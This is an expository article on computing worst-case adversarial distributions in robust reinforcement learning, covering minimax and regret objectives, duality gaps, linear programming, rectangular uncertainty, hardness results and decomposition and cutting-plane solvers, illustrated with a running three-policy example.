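# Computing worst-case adversarial distributions in robust reinforcement learning: solvers and their convergence

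## The game between a policy and a distribution over environments

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. It usually trains in a simulator and then has to work in an environment that never matches the simulator exactly. Robust reinforcement learning prepares for this mismatch by considering a set of environments the agent might face and looking for behaviour that does well even in the least favourable one. The theory treats the choice of environment as the move of an opponent, called the adversary (or sometimes "Nature"). The adversary is a way to state a guarantee and doesn't imply that the world is hostile. The adversary's best move is often a probability distribution over several environments, and researchers have developed a family of solvers to compute it.

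### Policies, returns and the worst case

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. At its most general it takes in everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The return of a policy is its expected total reward, either over a fixed number of steps or over an endless run in which a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks each later reward a little more. Write $U(\pi, e)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. The maxmin objective is then

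$$\max_{\pi} \min_{e} U(\pi, e),$$

the highest return that any policy can guarantee across the whole set. The set itself comes from the modeller. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of an engineer who estimates transition probabilities from a limited record of past data and admits every environment whose probabilities lie close to the estimates.

A game with three policies and three environments is enough to show how this works. The entries are returns.

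| | E1 | E2 | E3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| P2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best single policy is P2, which guarantees 4. The agent can do better by rolling a die before the episode starts and playing P1 on a six and P2 otherwise. Its expected return is then $\frac{1}{6}\cdot 10 + \frac{5}{6}\cdot 4 = 5$ in E1, $\frac{5}{6}\cdot 6 = 5$ in E2, and 7 in E3, so the guarantee rises to 5. Game theorists call such a randomised choice a mixed strategy, and this one is $(1/6, 5/6, 0)$. The guarantee covers only the average return. If the die shows a six in E2, the agent plays P1 and gets a return of 0, which may matter to someone who deploys a single robot once.

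### Who moves first

If the adversary sees the agent's strategy before choosing, but not the outcomes of the agent's random choices, it gains nothing by choosing a distribution rather than a single environment. The agent's return under any distribution is a weighted average of its returns in the single environments, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so putting all the weight on the worst environment is at least as good for the adversary. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves two lemmas that establish the same result for regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return. For any policy, the largest regret over all distributions equals the largest regret over single environments, provided the adversary can choose point masses, the distributions with all their weight on one environment.

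An agent that knows the distribution also has no need to randomize, because some deterministic policy is always a best response to that distribution, though the policy may have to depend on the history.

If the adversary must commit first and chooses E1, the agent plays P1 and earns 10. Choosing E2 lets the agent earn 6 and choosing E3 lets it earn 7, so the adversary's best single environment is E2. If the adversary instead puts weight $q$ on E1 and $1-q$ on E2, P1 earns $10q$ and P2 earns $6 - 2q$. The first rises with $q$ and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at $q = 1/2$. There both earn 5 and P3 earns 3. No distribution can hold the agent below 5, because the agent's mixture $(1/6, 5/6, 0)$ earns at least 5 in every environment. The worst-case distribution is therefore $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$, which gives E3 no weight because P1 and P2 both earn 7 there.

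Searching for the environment in which a robust policy does worst does not necessarily find the worst-case distribution. The robust mixture $(1/6, 5/6, 0)$ earns exactly 5 in both E1 and E2, so the search may return either of them or any blend, yet an agent retrained on E1 alone would earn 10. A best response to the worst-case distribution is not necessarily robust either. P1 is one such response, and it earns 0 in E2. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn more generally that, with finitely many policies, at least two best responses tie at the worst-case distribution, and the robust policy has to mix them. In their experiment with two randomly generated MDPs and five-step episodes, two policies tie at the worst-case distribution and each is better on one side of it, while the robust mixture has the same regret under every distribution.

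### The minimax theorem and where it stops

Moving second never hurts, so in any game of this kind

$$\max_{\text{agent}} \min_{\text{adversary}} U \;\le\; \min_{\text{adversary}} \max_{\text{agent}} U.$$

In the running example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 6 when the players are restricted to single policies and single environments. When both players can use mixtures, both sides equal 5. If the two sides are equal, the game has a value, and the order of moves does not affect what either player can secure.

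The minimax theorem gives conditions under which this happens. For MDPs, Kleine Buening and colleagues state it for a finite set of environments with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed number of steps. Under those conditions there are finitely many deterministic policies, and every randomised policy is equivalent to a mixture of them. The return is then linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed, which is all that the classical theorem for matrix games requires. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same theorem to a finite sample of environments and adds that a game may have many equilibria, but they all have the same value. Two solvers can therefore return different worst-case distributions that are both correct.

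If the agent has memory, it doesn't matter whether it randomises once at the start or at every step. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, show how to turn a mixture of policies into one policy that randomises as it goes, by storing the outcomes of the random draws as part of the state. A memoryless policy can replace the mixture in a narrower case, where the objective depends only on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) uses the result that a single policy can reproduce the mixture's frequencies in this case.

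Memory matters for a deeper reason as well: an environment that stays fixed is one the agent can learn about. Grand-Clément has a small example. From a starting state the agent picks one of two actions. One leads to a good state worth a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state worth nothing, after which the agent returns to the start and chooses again, for ever. In the first environment action 1 is the good one; in the second it is action 2. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin each time, and guarantees

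$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

A policy with memory tosses a coin once, sees where it lands, and chooses correctly ever after, for a guarantee of

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right).$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ these come to about 2.37 and 4.29. If the adversary had to commit openly to one of the two environments, the agent would never choose wrongly and would get about 4.74. Tossing a fair coin between them limits the agent to exactly the second value, about 4.29. Randomizing therefore reduces the agent's return only by what it loses in one round of not knowing which environment it is in.

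The theorem can fail in several ways, most simply when the agent is not allowed to randomise. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) gives an example in which the agent picks a number $a$ and the adversary a number $b$, both between $-1$ and $1$. The reward is the square of $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$, where $\alpha$ measures the adversary's influence. Take $\alpha = 1/4$. If the agent commits to $a = 1$, the adversary picks $b = -1$ and the reward is 0.25. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is $b = 0$, and the agent can then get 0.5625. If the agent instead plays $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the cross terms cancel on average, and its expected reward is at least 0.5625 whatever the adversary does.

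The game is harder to analyze when the set of environments is infinite. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general result, Sion's theorem. Under this theorem, the order in which the two players choose doesn't matter if both choose from convex sets (any blend of two permitted choices is also permitted) and one of the sets is also compact (roughly, closed and bounded). That covers many infinite problems. But Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the game has a value when the adversary chooses from an uncountable family of standard distributions over MDPs, such as products of Dirichlet distributions. They also caution that a value may not exist when the agent's policy has to come from a fixed parametric family. Neural network policies belong to such families, so the theorem doesn't cover much of the practical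 work.

### Why many authors prefer regret

If the running example had a fourth, broken environment in which every policy earns 0, an adversary minimising the return would put all its weight there. The value of the game would drop to 0 and every policy would attain it, so the maxmin objective would no longer distinguish a good policy from a useless one. Kleine Buening and colleagues switch from return to regret for this reason. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same fault in practice, where an adversary that designs mazes to minimise the agent's reward has an incentive to wall off the goal.

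Regret compares the agent with what was possible:

$$R(\pi, e) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', e) - U(\pi, e).$$

Every policy has regret 0 in the broken environment, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it. The agent now tries to make its largest regret as small as possible, an objective called minimax regret. The best returns in the original three environments are 10, 6 and 7, which give the following table of regrets.

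| Regret | E1 | E2 | E3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| P2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| P3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The adversary's best distribution is still $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$, because it must make P1 and P2 tie, and subtracting each environment's entries from a constant doesn't change which distributions do that. The agent must equalise its regret in E1 and E2, whose columns have shifted relative to each other, so its mixture moves to $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. Its regret is then 3 in both environments, and the value of the game is 3. In a larger game, the adversary's distribution would usually change too, because a different set of environments would have positive probability.

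The two objectives protect against different losses. The regret mixture earns 7 in E1 but only 3 in E2, which is below the 5 that the maxmin mixture guarantees. The maxmin mixture has a regret of 5 in E1. An operator who cannot survive a return below 5 should not minimise regret, even if that objective works well in training.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under three conditions. Such a policy must exist, every outcome must count as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must exceed the spread of returns within each class. A policy that succeeds wherever it can has regret no larger than the spread within a class, whereas any policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret at least as large as the gap.

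Computing regret requires the best achievable return in each environment, and finding that return is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Dennis and colleagues approximate it by training a second agent alongside the first. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out another problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Once the agent's regret can fall no further in the worst environments, the adversary offers only those environments, and learning stagnates even if the agent could still improve elsewhere. In the running example, an agent that earned 4 in E3, where it could have earned 7, would still have a worst-case regret of 3, so doing better in E3 would not improve its objective.

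The minimax theorem does not hold for every definition of regret. The definition above compares the agent with an expert who knows the environment, but another compares it with an expert who knows only the adversary's distribution. If the adversary commits first, the agent also knows the distribution and can match that second expert, so the regret under the second definition is always 0. If the agent commits first, the adversary answers with a single environment, so the two definitions coincide and the regret in the running example is 3. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the game with the second definition has no value whenever two of the environments have no optimal policy in common.

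### The duality gap

A solver hands back a strategy $p$ for the agent and a distribution $q$ for the adversary. The duality gap measures how far the pair is from equilibrium:

$$\text{gap}(p, q) = \max_{i} U(P_i, q) - \min_{j} U(p, E_j).$$

The upper part, $\max_i U(P_i, q)$, is the best return that any policy gets against the adversary's distribution. It involves $q$ alone, and it can never be less than the value $v$ of the game, since $v$ is the lowest figure to which any distribution can hold the agent. The lower part, $\min_j U(p, E_j)$, is the worst return of the agent's strategy in any environment. It involves $p$ alone and can never exceed $v$. This is the guarantee that *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) derives for any matrix game: an optimal mixture secures the value against every opponent, however clever. The gap therefore splits into two pieces, neither of them negative:

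$$\text{gap}(p, q) = \Big(\max_i U(P_i, q) - v\Big) + \Big(v - \min_j U(p, E_j)\Big).$$

The first piece is the adversary's error and the second is the agent's. Suppose a solver for the running example stops at the uniform distribution $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ and the single policy P2. P1 and P2 both earn $17/3$, about 5.67, against this distribution, and the worst return of P2 is 4. The gap is about 1.67, of which 0.67 is the adversary's error and 1 is the agent's. A user who does not know that $v = 5$ cannot split the gap this way, but can still conclude that $v$ lies between 4 and 5.67 and that neither player's error exceeds 1.67.

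So the gap can be well above zero even when the distribution is an exact worst case. When $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ is paired with P1, one of its best responses, the gap is 5, and all of it comes from the agent's part. A gap of zero shows that no other distribution does more harm, but others may do as much. If E1 had an exact duplicate, the adversary could divide the weight of 1/2 between the two copies in any proportion and the gap would stay at zero. For regret, the two parts swap places, so the gap is the agent's worst regret minus the smallest regret that any policy has under $q$. Both forms require optimizing over policies and over environments, which is easy with a table of nine numbers, but in a large problem each optimization is a search that may miss the optimum.

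### What the adversary may choose

So far the adversary has chosen a distribution, and one environment drawn from it has stayed fixed for the whole episode. Other formulations let the adversary choose new dynamics at every step, and its power then depends largely on what it has seen before choosing. Grand-Clément distinguishes an adversary that sees the current state and the agent's action, one that sees only the state, and one that must choose before seeing either. Wang and colleagues illustrate the first two with a shop that orders stock each day. An adversary that sees only the stock level can choose demand that is bad for the shop at that level. If it also sees the order, it can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, which real customers cannot do.

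This freedom can lower the agent's guarantee. In Grand-Clément's example of the good and the bad state, memory doesn't help the agent if the adversary may switch environments on every visit. The agent's best strategy is then to toss a coin each time, and its guarantee at $\gamma = 0.9$ falls from 4.29 back to 2.37. But the computation gets easier. Choosing the dynamics in each state independently of the others is called rectangular uncertainty, and most of the efficient exact methods depend on it.

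Another kind of adversary acts during the episode and leaves the environment unchanged. It may blend its own action into the agent's, as in the example with the squared reward, or push a simulated robot with extra forces. Wang and colleagues treat the choice of adversary as dependent on the application. An adversary that is too weak leaves out changes that will occur in practice, while one that is too strong trains the agent to be overly cautious.

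In principle, all of these fit into a table like the one above, with a row for each policy and a column for each complete plan of the adversary, but the table quickly becomes too large to write out. A problem with ten states and four actions has $4^{10}$ deterministic policies without memory, over a million, and far more policies with memory. Solvers differ mainly in how they search this space without listing all of it. Linear programming exploits the structure of the decision process. Fictitious play and double oracle compute one best response after another, generating rows and columns as needed. Gradient methods adjust the two players' parameters in small steps, without listing any rows or columns.

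## When the worst case can be computed exactly

### A linear program for the adversary

Linear programming solves any game whose returns fit in a finite table. A linear program optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, and standard software handles instances with many thousands of variables. The adversary chooses a probability $q_j$ for each environment and a ceiling $v$, and pushes the ceiling as low as it can while every policy's average return stays at or below it:

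$$\min_{q,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j q_j\, U(P_i, E_j) \le v \;\text{ for every policy } i, \qquad \sum_j q_j = 1, \quad q_j \ge 0.$$

For the running example, the three policies give the constraints

$$10q_1 + 7q_3 \le v, \qquad 4q_1 + 6q_2 + 7q_3 \le v, \qquad 3 \le v.$$

Multiplying the constraint for P1 by 1/6 and the constraint for P2 by 5/6, then adding them, gives $5q_1 + 5q_2 + 7q_3 \le v$. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the left side equals $5 + 2q_3$, so the ceiling $v$ is at least 5 and can equal 5 only if $q_3 = 0$. The constraint for P1 then requires $q_1 \le 1/2$, and the constraint for P2 requires $q_1 \ge 1/2$. The only worst-case distribution in this game is therefore $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$.

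The multipliers 1/6 and 5/6 are the agent's robust mixture. Every linear program has a companion problem, the dual, whose variables are weights on the constraints. This program has one constraint per policy, so the dual variables are probabilities of policies and the dual is the agent's own maxmin problem. Solvers return both solutions, which can be checked by computing the duality gap. The gap is zero at the optimum, up to rounding error. The program for regret is the same except that the adversary maximizes a lower bound on the policies' regrets instead of minimizing an upper bound on their returns.

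### Too many policies to list

Each environment adds one variable to this program and each policy adds one constraint. The program is hard to solve because there are so many constraints. In an environment with two states, two actions, a fixed starting state and five steps, a deterministic policy with memory specifies an action for each of the $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ possible state histories. This gives $2^{31}$ policies, about 2.1 billion. A sixth step raises the count to $2^{63}$, about 9 quintillion.

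If the environments differ only in their rewards, there is a way around the list. Grand-Clément describes a policy by its state-action frequencies $\mu(s,a)$, the discounted number of times it expects to take action $a$ in state $s$. The frequencies that some policy can produce are exactly the non-negative ones that satisfy one linear equation per state, which balances the visits coming in against the visits going out. The return is linear in them. With $K$ candidate reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the agent's problem becomes

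$$\max_{\mu,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_k(s,a) \;\text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K,$$

together with the balance equations. For ten states and four actions this takes 40 frequencies, where the list of memoryless policies had over a million entries. The dual weights on the $K$ reward constraints are the worst-case distribution over reward functions.

This program solves a game in which the agent never observes its rewards, which can lower the return it can guarantee. Grand-Clément's example has one state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it can't see its rewards, its best strategy is to choose at random each time, which guarantees an expected return of 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If it sees the first reward, it knows which action to repeat and can guarantee $\frac{1}{2}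 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 9.5$. The difference disappears if the set of reward functions also contains every weighted average of the two, because the adversary can then give both actions a reward of 1/2, and seeing the rewards doesn't help the agent.

Environments with different dynamics are harder to handle, because the same policy produces different frequencies in each. The problem stays linear if the variables are weights on histories, since the probability of a history is a factor that depends only on the policy times a factor that depends only on the environment. But in the example with two states and two actions, the number of histories quadruples with each extra step.

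### Rectangular uncertainty and robust dynamic programming

Most exact methods for uncertain dynamics therefore describe the uncertainty state by state instead of listing environments. This is called rectangular uncertainty, and it comes in two versions. Under s-rectangular uncertainty, the adversary picks the transition probabilities for all the actions in a state together, independently of the other states. Under sa-rectangular uncertainty, it picks them separately for each pair of state and action. In both cases the adversary's choice has the same structure as a memoryless policy, which also sets the action probabilities in each state independently of the other states.

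Suppose the agent's policy $\pi$ is fixed. Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst dynamics for it is itself a Markov decision process, with the adversary as the decision-maker. The states are the same. The adversary's "action" in state $s$ is a choice of transition probabilities $P_s$ from the permitted set $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is minus the agent's expected reward. A deterministic memoryless policy for the adversary names one $P_s$ for every state, and so amounts to one complete environment. If $v(s)$ is the agent's worst-case return from state $s$, then

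$$v(s) = \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big).$$

Value iteration solves these equations by starting from any guess for $v$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, which takes one small minimisation per state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Combining the dynamics that attain the minimum in each state gives an environment that is worst from every starting state.

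To find the robust policy, we take a maximum over the agent's action probabilities outside the minimum, so each state's update becomes a small maxmin problem. If the adversary has finitely many candidates in a state, this is the matrix game above, with actions as rows and candidates as columns. In the previous section's example with the good and the bad state, only the start state gives either player a real choice. If $v$ is its value, the agent gets $\gamma(1 + \gamma v)$ for the right action and $\gamma^2 v$ for the wrong one. Both players choose each of their two options with probability 1/2, so $v = \gamma/2 + \gamma^2 v$, which gives 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

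The iteration can stop once a round changes no state's value by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, because every value is then within $\epsilon$ of its true value. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a first round that changes the values by at most 1, Grand-Clément's bound gives at most 70 rounds. The guarantee is looser for the policy computed from these values, which may fall short of the optimum by up to $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.18 in this example.

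Grand-Clément proves that if the permitted sets are s-rectangular, convex and compact, some memoryless policy is optimal even among policies with memory, and the order of moves doesn't matter. The minimax theorem does not prove this directly because the return over a whole episode, as a function of the dynamics, does not meet the theorem's conditions. The proof instead applies the theorem to each state's update, where the objective is linear in each player's choice, and uses rectangularity to combine the results across states.

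Robust dynamic programming produces a single worst-case environment, not a distribution over fixed environments. Grand-Clément shows that if nature redraws the dynamics of each state independently at every step, only the average of the draws affects the return. The adversary's fair coin in the example is thus equivalent to one environment in which either action leads to the good state half the time. The game is different if the adversary tosses its coin only once, before the episode, in which case an agent with memory guarantees 4.29.

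Exact computation also has a minor limitation here, because an optimal policy can require irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément gives an s-rectangular problem with two states, two actions and whole-number data in which the optimal policy plays one action with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$. A linear program with rational data always has a rational solution, so no such program reproduces this policy, though value iteration approaches it to any accuracy. Another approach, a convex reformulation from 2025, penalizes the agent for departing from uniformly random play, at a rate of $1/b$ per unit of divergence, and then changes variables to make the problem convex. The penalty lowers the computed value by at most $\log|A| / (b(1-\gamma))$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $b = 1000$, this bound is about 0.014.

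### When states share an unknown

Rectangularity fails whenever one unknown quantity, such as floor friction or motor wear, affects several states. In a one-step version of an example from Grand-Clément, the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and an unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects both. In A, the agent's better action earns $1 - p$. In B, the agent can take 0 for certain or choose an action that earns $2p - 1$ on average.

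A state-by-state calculation sets $p = 1$ in A, where the agent then earns 0, and $p = 0$ in B, where the agent then declines the gamble and also earns 0. The computed guarantee is 0. But no environment in the set has $p$ equal to 1 and 0 at once. If the agent gambles half the time in B, its expected return is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

for every value of $p$. The state-by-state answer is safe in the sense that it never promises too much, but the agent that follows it never gambles and earns nothing when $p = 1$.

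Taking the links between states into account can make the problem intractable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved this in 2013 by a reduction from integer feasibility, the question of whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution in which every variable is 0 or 1. In a simplified version of the construction, the adversary chooses numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ between 0 and 1 that satisfy the inequalities. Each episode picks an index $j$ at random, continues from a first state to a second with probability $x_j$, and from the second gives a reward of 1 with probability $1 - x_j$. The agent has no decisions to make, and its expected reward is the average of $x_j(1 - x_j)$, which is 0 exactly when every $x_j$ is 0 or 1. Computing the worst-case return would therefore show whether the inequalities have a 0–1 solution. Integer feasibility is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance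 in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. If the adversary could choose the two probabilities independently, it would set the first to 0 and the problem would be trivial.

Grand-Clément presents another proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, which starts from the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every node once and returns to its start. The nodes become states, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it is at the starting node. The adversary chooses transition probabilities along the network's links. The probabilities into each node must sum to 1, and so must those out of it. The adversary minimizes the return by keeping the agent away from the start for as long as possible. With $n$ nodes, the return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the adversary can reach this minimum only if the network has such a route.

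Both proofs concern a fixed policy. So for a general set of environments, even the worst-case return of a given policy, which is the lower part of the duality gap, can be intractable to compute. The proofs apply to the hardest instances, and a particular problem may still be easy.

### What special structure recovers

Some sets that aren't rectangular become tractable under extra assumptions. One class, called r-rectangular, builds every transition probability from a few unknown distributions, or factors:

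$$P(s,a,\cdot) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\, w^i,$$

where the adversary chooses each factor $w^i$ independently and the mixing weights $u_{sa}$ are known. The same factor appears in many states, so the adversary cannot treat the states separately. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, this doesn't matter. The adversary wants each factor to lead to states of low value, and that wish is the same wherever the factor appears. Grand-Clément makes the argument precise by adding one extra state per factor, which turns the problem into an sa-rectangular one.

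The assumption about rewards is essential. If rewards may also depend on the next state, evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. With such rewards, memory can also improve the guarantee. In a two-state example with one factor and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best memoryless policy guarantees $-3.33$, while a policy that adapts after observing one transition guarantees $-2.66$.

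Another model lets the adversary depart from the nominal dynamics at most $k$ times in any run. Adding a counter of past departures to the state makes dynamic programming work again. A generalisation called k-rectangularity covers finite-horizon problems in which the adversary's past choices can leave at most $k$ different sets of possible futures, and the number of states then grows by a factor of at most $k$. Both models require the agent to see the transition probabilities that the adversary chose, or at least to count the departures, but a real agent usually sees only the state it reached.

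Grand-Clément also draws on 2026 results showing that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest condition under which the state-by-state equations hold for evaluating policies, or under which one policy is optimal from every starting distribution. The tractable exceptions either restrict the rewards or rely on richer observations. Grand-Clément suggests that working directly with rectangular sets may be easier, since sets like the r-rectangular ones give the same answers as their rectangular extensions.

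### Minimax regret with uncertain rewards

The difficulty returns when the objective is regret, even if the dynamics are known. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) observe that people find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences. Someone may be able to say whether a reward is at least 5 but not what it is. The answers to such questions leave a set of possible reward vectors $r$, which they describe by linear inequalities and assume to be bounded. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over this set.

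If $f$ is the vector of the agent's state-action frequencies and $g$ that of a rival policy, the worst-case regret of $f$ is

$$MR(f) = \max_{r}\,\max_{g}\; (r \cdot g - r \cdot f).$$

The adversary chooses both the reward and the rival, and the product $r \cdot g$ makes the problem non-convex. Dynamic programming doesn't help, because it would let the adversary choose a different reward function at each stage. The worst reward vector always lies at a corner of the permitted set, but there are too many corners to list. For example, ten states and four actions give 40 rewards, and if each is known only to lie between two bounds, the set has $2^{40}$ corners, about a trillion.

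Regan and Boutilier avoid the list by Benders' decomposition, a method that generates constraints as it needs them. A master linear program holds a short list of pairs $(g_i, r_i)$ and solves

$$\min_{f,\,\delta} \; \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_i \cdot g_i - r_i \cdot f \le \delta \;\text{ for every pair on the list},$$

along with the balance equations for $f$. A subproblem then takes the resulting $f$, gives the adversary back its full freedom and computes $MR(f)$. If $MR(f)$ exceeds $\delta$, the reward and rival that attain it form the most violated constraint, which joins the list before the master runs again. If $MR(f)$ equals $\delta$, no constraint outside the list is violated and $f$ is optimal.

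The same loop solves the regret version of the running example in two rounds after its start. Suppose the list begins with E1 alone. The master picks P1, whose regret there is 0. The subproblem finds that P1 has a regret of 6 in E2, so E2 joins the list. The master now picks the mixture $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ with $\delta = 3$. The regrets of this mixture are 3, 3 and 0, their maximum equals $\delta$, and the loop stops without ever having added E3. The dual weights on the two constraints are 1/2 and 1/2, which is the worst-case distribution. (Double oracle applies the same idea to both players' options.)

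The subproblem is where integers come in. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer program (MIP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each state-action pair there is a variable $I_a(s)$, equal to 1 if the rival policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and the variables for each state sum to 1. With $V(s)$ for the rival's value in a state and $Q(s,a)$ for its value after taking action $a$ there, the essential constraint is

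$$V(s) \le Q(s,a) + M\,\big(1 - I_a(s)\big),$$

where $M$ is a large constant. For the chosen action the last term vanishes and $V(s)$ cannot exceed $Q(s,a)$. For any other action, $M$ is large enough that the constraint has no effect. The program maximises the rival's value from the start minus $r \cdot f$. All the products of unknowns have gone, and the integers are the price.

The master is close to an ordinary linear program for an MDP, so the subproblem takes nearly all the computing time. Regan and Boutilier therefore also try a faster version of the subproblem that drops the whole-number requirement. The relaxed values of $V$ can be too high, because fractions of $M$ can be added to them, but the accompanying reward vector is still permitted. Solving an ordinary MDP for that reward gives a regret that the adversary can inflict, though perhaps not the largest. The loop is then no longer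 guaranteed to converge, and the master's $\delta$ is only a lower bound on the minimax regret. This bound can help to choose the next question for the user, which was Regan and Boutilier's purpose, but it does not limit the regret of a deployed policy.

### Branch and bound, and what it certifies

The standard method for solving a mixed-integer program is branch and bound. For a maximisation problem like the regret subproblem, the solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program. Removing a requirement can only raise the maximum, so the result is an upper bound. If a binary variable comes out fractional, say $I_a(s) = 0.4$, the solver splits the problem into two branches, fixing that variable at 0 in one and 1 in the other, and solves the relaxed program on each. The adversary can achieve the regret of any whole-number solution the solver finds, so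 that regret is a lower bound on the maximum. The solver can discard any branch whose upper bound is no higher than the best lower bound found so far, because that branch cannot contain a better solution.

At any moment, the true maximum lies between the value of the best solution found and the highest upper bound among the branches still open. If the solver has found a regret of 6.0 and no open branch can exceed 6.3, the user knows the worst regret to within 0.3 and can stop or set a tighter tolerance and wait. In the worst case, the number of branches the solver must visit grows exponentially with the number of states. An unnecessarily large $M$ makes the upper bounds loose, so the solver can drop few branches early. Regan and Boutilier therefore compute a separate $M$ for each state and action from the best and worst conceivable rewards.

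A single run of the solver certifies a worst environment for one fixed policy. In Regan and Boutilier's method, this is the worst reward function for the current $f$. As the running example showed, the worst environment for a policy, even a robust one, need not be the worst-case distribution.

Certifying the distribution requires bounds from both the master and the subproblem. The master's $\delta$ never exceeds the minimax regret, because the adversary has only a short list to choose from, and the solver's upper bound on $MR(f)$ never falls below it. Suppose $\delta$ is 5.9, and the subproblem solver has found a solution with regret 6.0 and an upper bound of 6.3. The minimax regret then lies between 5.9 and 6.3. The policy $f$ is within 0.4 of optimal, and so is the distribution formed by the master's dual weights, since no policy has an average regret below 5.9 under it. The stopping test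 must compare $\delta$ with the upper bound of 6.3. If it uses the best solution found so far instead, the loop can stop while a worse reward function remains in an unexplored branch.

### Cutting away distributions

Kleine Buening and colleagues search the space of distributions directly, using a cutting-plane method that applies to a finite set of environments. The method needs one oracle that returns an optimal policy for any given distribution and another that evaluates a policy in each environment.

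At each step the method keeps a region of distributions that might still contain the worst case. It picks a distribution $\beta_t$ near the region's centre of gravity, uses the first oracle to find a best response $\pi_t$, and uses the second to find the regret of $\pi_t$ in every environment. The average regret of $\pi_t$ under any distribution $\beta$ is the sum of these regrets weighted by $\beta$. If this average is lower than it was under $\beta_t$, then $\beta$ cannot be the worst case, because the agent could play $\pi_t$ and have lower regret than the minimum possible under $\beta_t$. The method discards all such distributions, which lie on one side of a plane through $\beta_t$.

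In the running example, the search might start at $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, where P1 and P2 tie with an average regret of 2. If the oracle returns P1, whose only regret is 6 in E2, the search discards every distribution that gives E2 less than 1/3, which removes 5/9 of the region. The centre of the remaining region is $(2/9, 5/9, 2/9)$. The best response there is P2, whose only regret is in E1, so the search also discards every distribution that gives E1 less than 2/9. The next centre is about $(0.37, 0.48, 0.15)$, which is closer to the answer $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$.

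The exact centre of gravity is slow to compute in larger problems, so the method estimates it from random samples of the region. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Bertsimas and Vempala's earlier guarantee that each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. If every cut does so, at most $(2/3)^T$ of the original volume is left after $T$ cuts, and 35 cuts reduce it to less than a millionth.

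However, a region with a small volume can still be wide, which leaves the answer imprecise. With 16 environments, the distributions form a 15-dimensional space, and a region with a millionth of the original volume can still be about 40% as wide as the original in every direction. Making it a hundred times narrower in every direction would mean reducing the volume to $10^{-30}$ of the original, which takes about 171 cuts. The region may also end up long and thin, so that the distribution is well determined in some directions and poorly in others. The average regret that each oracle call returns is more informative than the volume, because it is a lower bound on the value of the game.

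In the example, the robust policy is a mixture of P1 and P2, but the best response at the final distribution is only one of them. The oracle has already returned both, so solving the linear program for a matrix game over the policies collected so far finds the mixture, which has a regret of 3. The mixture's worst-case regret is an upper bound on the value, so the two bounds together certify the answer here too.

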